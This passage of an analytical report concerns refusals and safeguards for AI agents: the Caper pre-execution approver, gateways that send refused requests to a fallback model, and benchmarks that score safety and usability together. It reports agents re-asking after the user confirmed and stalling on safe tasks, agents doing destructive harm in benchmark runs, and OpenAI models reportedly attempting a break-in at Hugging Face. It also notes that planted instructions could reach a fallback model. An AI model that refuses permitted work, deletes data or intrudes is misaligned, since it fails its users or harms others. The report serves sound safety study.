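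Hugging Face's log analysis is a more promising case. Reconstructing what an intruder did helps defenders a lot and adds little to an attack that has already happened. The request should pass if the classifier rates the analysis rather than the attack code in the log.

Ignoring everything users say about their intent loses some information. Honest users have no reason to say they plan to steal data, so an admission of malice is much stronger evidence than a claim of permission. A provider could disregard reassuring statements and still act on incriminating ones.

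Irregular has not measured how many needless refusals the framework would prevent. Human experts assign the ratings, and a provider would first have to train a classifier to reproduce them. The framework also treats each prompt separately, so it could miss a harmful project that an attacker has split across several prompts. Giving the classifier the agent's history would help to expose this, but the classifier would then see the break-in report again.

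### Running a command before approving it

Approval systems for coding agents usually judge a command by its text. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same text can have very different effects. A command to clear old build files might delete only those files in one project but all the source code in another, depending on the script it runs.

Their system, Caper, checks what a command does before the agent can continue:

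1. It saves a snapshot of the container, the isolated environment in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with the network switched off, and records file changes, attempted connections and reads of sensitive files. The agent doesn't receive the output yet.
3. It condenses the record into a short report. The median report was 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 for the full record.
4. A separate language model reads the report, the command, the user's task and the earlier conversation, then allows or blocks the command.
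5. If the model allows it, Caper keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent a reason, so that it can try another way.

In one task, a command to update a database would also have deleted three tables. Caper's report showed that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the approver blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the update script, which completed the task and left the tables intact.

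Wu and colleagues tested Caper on two benchmarks for agents. SABER has 682 tasks in which the obvious way to do a reasonable job causes harm. The other benchmark, YoloFS-Ext, hides file damage inside a tool that the user asks the agent to run. Each of its 102 dangerous tasks has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Approval method | Harm on SABER | Harm on YoloFS-Ext | Safe twins blocked |
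|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7 | 71.6 | – |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8 | 62.7 | 3.9 |
| Caper | 6.7 | 7.8 | 1.0 |
| Caper's approver without the report | – | 17.6 | 61.8 |
| Same approver with predicted effects | – | 3.9 | 61.8 |

The auto mode figures are for a version that used an OpenAI model as the classifier, so Anthropic's own set-up might score differently.

The last two rows show that Caper blocks so little because its approver sees a command's actual effects. When the approver had to predict those effects, it prevented slightly more harm but also blocked most of the harmless twins. Once it could see them, it blocked only one twin in 102, although with a sample of that size the true rate could be as high as about 5%.

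Surrounding text mattered much less once the approver had this evidence. With only the report and the command, harm fell to 1.0% and the approver blocked no twins, slightly better than with the full conversation. If the result holds more widely, an operator could withhold a break-in report from the approver without reducing safety. But deleting a protected file is suspicious in almost any job. If the user might have asked for a deletion, the approver would still need to read the task.

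On SABER, agents safely completed fewer tasks with Caper (48.6%) than without any approval system (57.4%), a drawback that doesn't appear in the results on the twins. Wu and colleagues emphasise that the share of safe outcomes held steady, but they count a task as safe if the agent declined it or paused before doing harm. Subtracting the reported outcomes from 100% shows that 25.5% of tasks with Caper ended in neither harm nor a safe outcome, compared with 13.7% without an approval system. Some of these may be stalls, but the main results don't break them down further.

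The delay is small. The approver took a median of 3.2 seconds per command, and the sandbox added about half a second to each approved command. Nine commands would add a little over half a minute to the certificate job.

Caper can't handle most of that job. Ordering a certificate requires the network, and a restart affects a live machine outside the container, so restoring a snapshot would not undo it. The hosting company could use Caper to test its installation script on a copy of a load balancer, then run the script on the real ones. Caper also can't help if a filter blocks the log or the model refuses to issue the command, because both happen before Caper has anything to run.

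### Keeping another model ready

Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and vet a capable model that they can run on their own machines before an incident happens. Cisco Talos describes four ways to arrange this:

- A company can host a model itself. No provider can then block a request, but the hardware is expensive, can take months to obtain and needs specialist staff.
- It can rent capacity from a service that runs the customer's chosen model without adding filters. Dedicated capacity is often scarce, and shared capacity may bring the filters back.
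- It can keep using a provider's model and install a gateway that detects refusals and sends those requests to a second model. The company must make sure that both models interpret a request in the same way.
- Several organisations in one industry can pay for a shared model. They would have to agree on rules, and might all need it at once during an attack on the whole industry.

Cisco Talos recommends that companies start by measuring how often models refuse their staff, but gives no refusal rates of its own. It also has a commercial interest, because Cisco sells security products to the teams Talos is advising. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) names Cisco among the companies that can build OpenAI's security models into their products, so Cisco could profit from selling tools that refuse less.

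The main objection is that a model without a provider's filter may have few safeguards of its own. Schneier notes in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* that OpenAI's models had no safety filters to stop them from trying to break into Hugging Face. Talos agrees that a fallback model needs safeguards, but wants the organisation using it to control them.

An automatic gateway makes this problem worse because it sends the fallback model only the requests that the first model refused. For illustration, suppose that 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, and that the first model refuses 90% of the harmful requests and 5% of the valid ones. The fallback then receives 90 harmful and 495 valid requests, so about 15% of its requests are harmful, compared with 1% of all requests. A company's own staff may send far fewer harmful requests, but instructions planted in a file could reach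 the fallback in the same way.

At 15%, the threshold rule requires blocking if a harmful action is 50 times as bad as a blocked task. The company can change that calculation by limiting what the fallback can do. For log analysis, it could give the model a copy of the log with no network access and no passwords, so a mistake would do little more than produce a bad report. The certificate job is harder because any model that restarts the load balancers needs access to them, so a human engineer is probably the better fallback.

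A company can also retrain an open-weight model to refuse less, but this may make the model worse at other tasks.

### Scoring safety and usability together

A developer can't reduce needless blocking safely without measuring both how often an agent refuses valid tasks and how often it helps when it shouldn't. Scale Labs notes that most safety benchmarks measure only the second. An agent that refuses everything would get a perfect score on those benchmarks.

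Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, propose reporting three rates together:

- The safety rate is the share of hazardous tasks in which the agent blocks or pauses the action.
- The usability rate is the share of safe tasks that it completes without unnecessary friction.
- The informed refusal rate is the share of its blocks that name the specific thing that is missing, such as an approval.

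The usability rate suits the problem of context-induced denial of service because refusals, stalls and needless confirmations all lower it.

Researchers tested agents with simulated tools for personnel records and server operations. Of the 144 tasks, 120 were hazardous because the agent lacked information, couldn't confirm the state of a system or had no clear authorisation. The other 24 were safe versions that supplied what was missing. In one of these, the agent has already asked whether to pay a bonus, and the user has said yes.

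In the first condition, the system prompt only told the agent to be helpful and not delay. In the second, the prompt asked it not to guess and to make sure the user wanted to go ahead with sensitive operations. The third added checks outside the model. Software looked for missing details before an action, and a separate model read the conversation to see whether the user had authorised it. After a server restart, the software also checked that the machine was running again.

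Each cell gives the safety rate followed by the usability rate, in per cent:

| Model | No safety instruction | Written instruction | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3 / 79.2 | 83.3 / 4.2 | 90.0 / 91.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7 / 29.2 | 75.8 / 8.3 | 90.0 / 79.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 / 45.8 | 81.7 / 62.5 | 90.8 / 91.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8 / 91.7 | 63.3 / 83.3 | 87.5 / 75.0 |

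The written instruction made GPT-4o look much safer, but the number of safe tasks it completed fell from 19 of 24 to one. According to Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, the instruction led some models to ask again even after the user had confirmed. A hosting company that adds a mild line about caution to its system prompt could therefore stop its own agent from completing safe tasks. The effect depends on the model, since Gemini 2.5 Pro became more usable with the same instruction.

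The results for the outside checks are less certain than they look. Agents given the checks were also told not to ask for confirmation again once the user had given it. No agents received this instruction without the checks, so the instruction alone might explain much of the recovery in usability. Each safe task also changes the score by more than four percentage points, and many of the tasks were reworded versions of the same few examples. Llama 3.1 8B completed four fewer safe tasks with the checks than with no safety instruction.

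The checks would also need adjusting for real servers. After a restart, the software retried its check up to five times at half-second intervals, so a load balancer that took ten seconds to start could trigger a false warning.

Benchmarks that score only completed tasks reward guessing over pausing, even when a wrong guess would do serious damage. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite a 2025 observation by Kapoor and colleagues that graders for web agents give zero both to an agent that declines to act and to one that leaks a user's credit card. If an agent is unsure which server to restart, a guess might earn a point, while a pause that leaves the task unfinished earns nothing.

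Suppose that a developer compares two agents on 100 tasks, with a penalty of 1 for each task left undone and 50 for each harmful act:

| Agent | Completed | Declined or paused | Harmful | Benchmark score | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 28 | 2 | 70 | 128 |
| B | 74 | 6 | 20 | 74 | 1,006 |

In this invented example, a developer who looked only at the benchmark score would choose agent B, which does about eight times as much damage. The developer also can't tell from the score how many of agent A's 28 pauses were needless. To reduce needless pauses without losing justified ones, the developer needs tasks with both safe and hazardous versions, and scoring that credits correct pauses as well as finished jobs.
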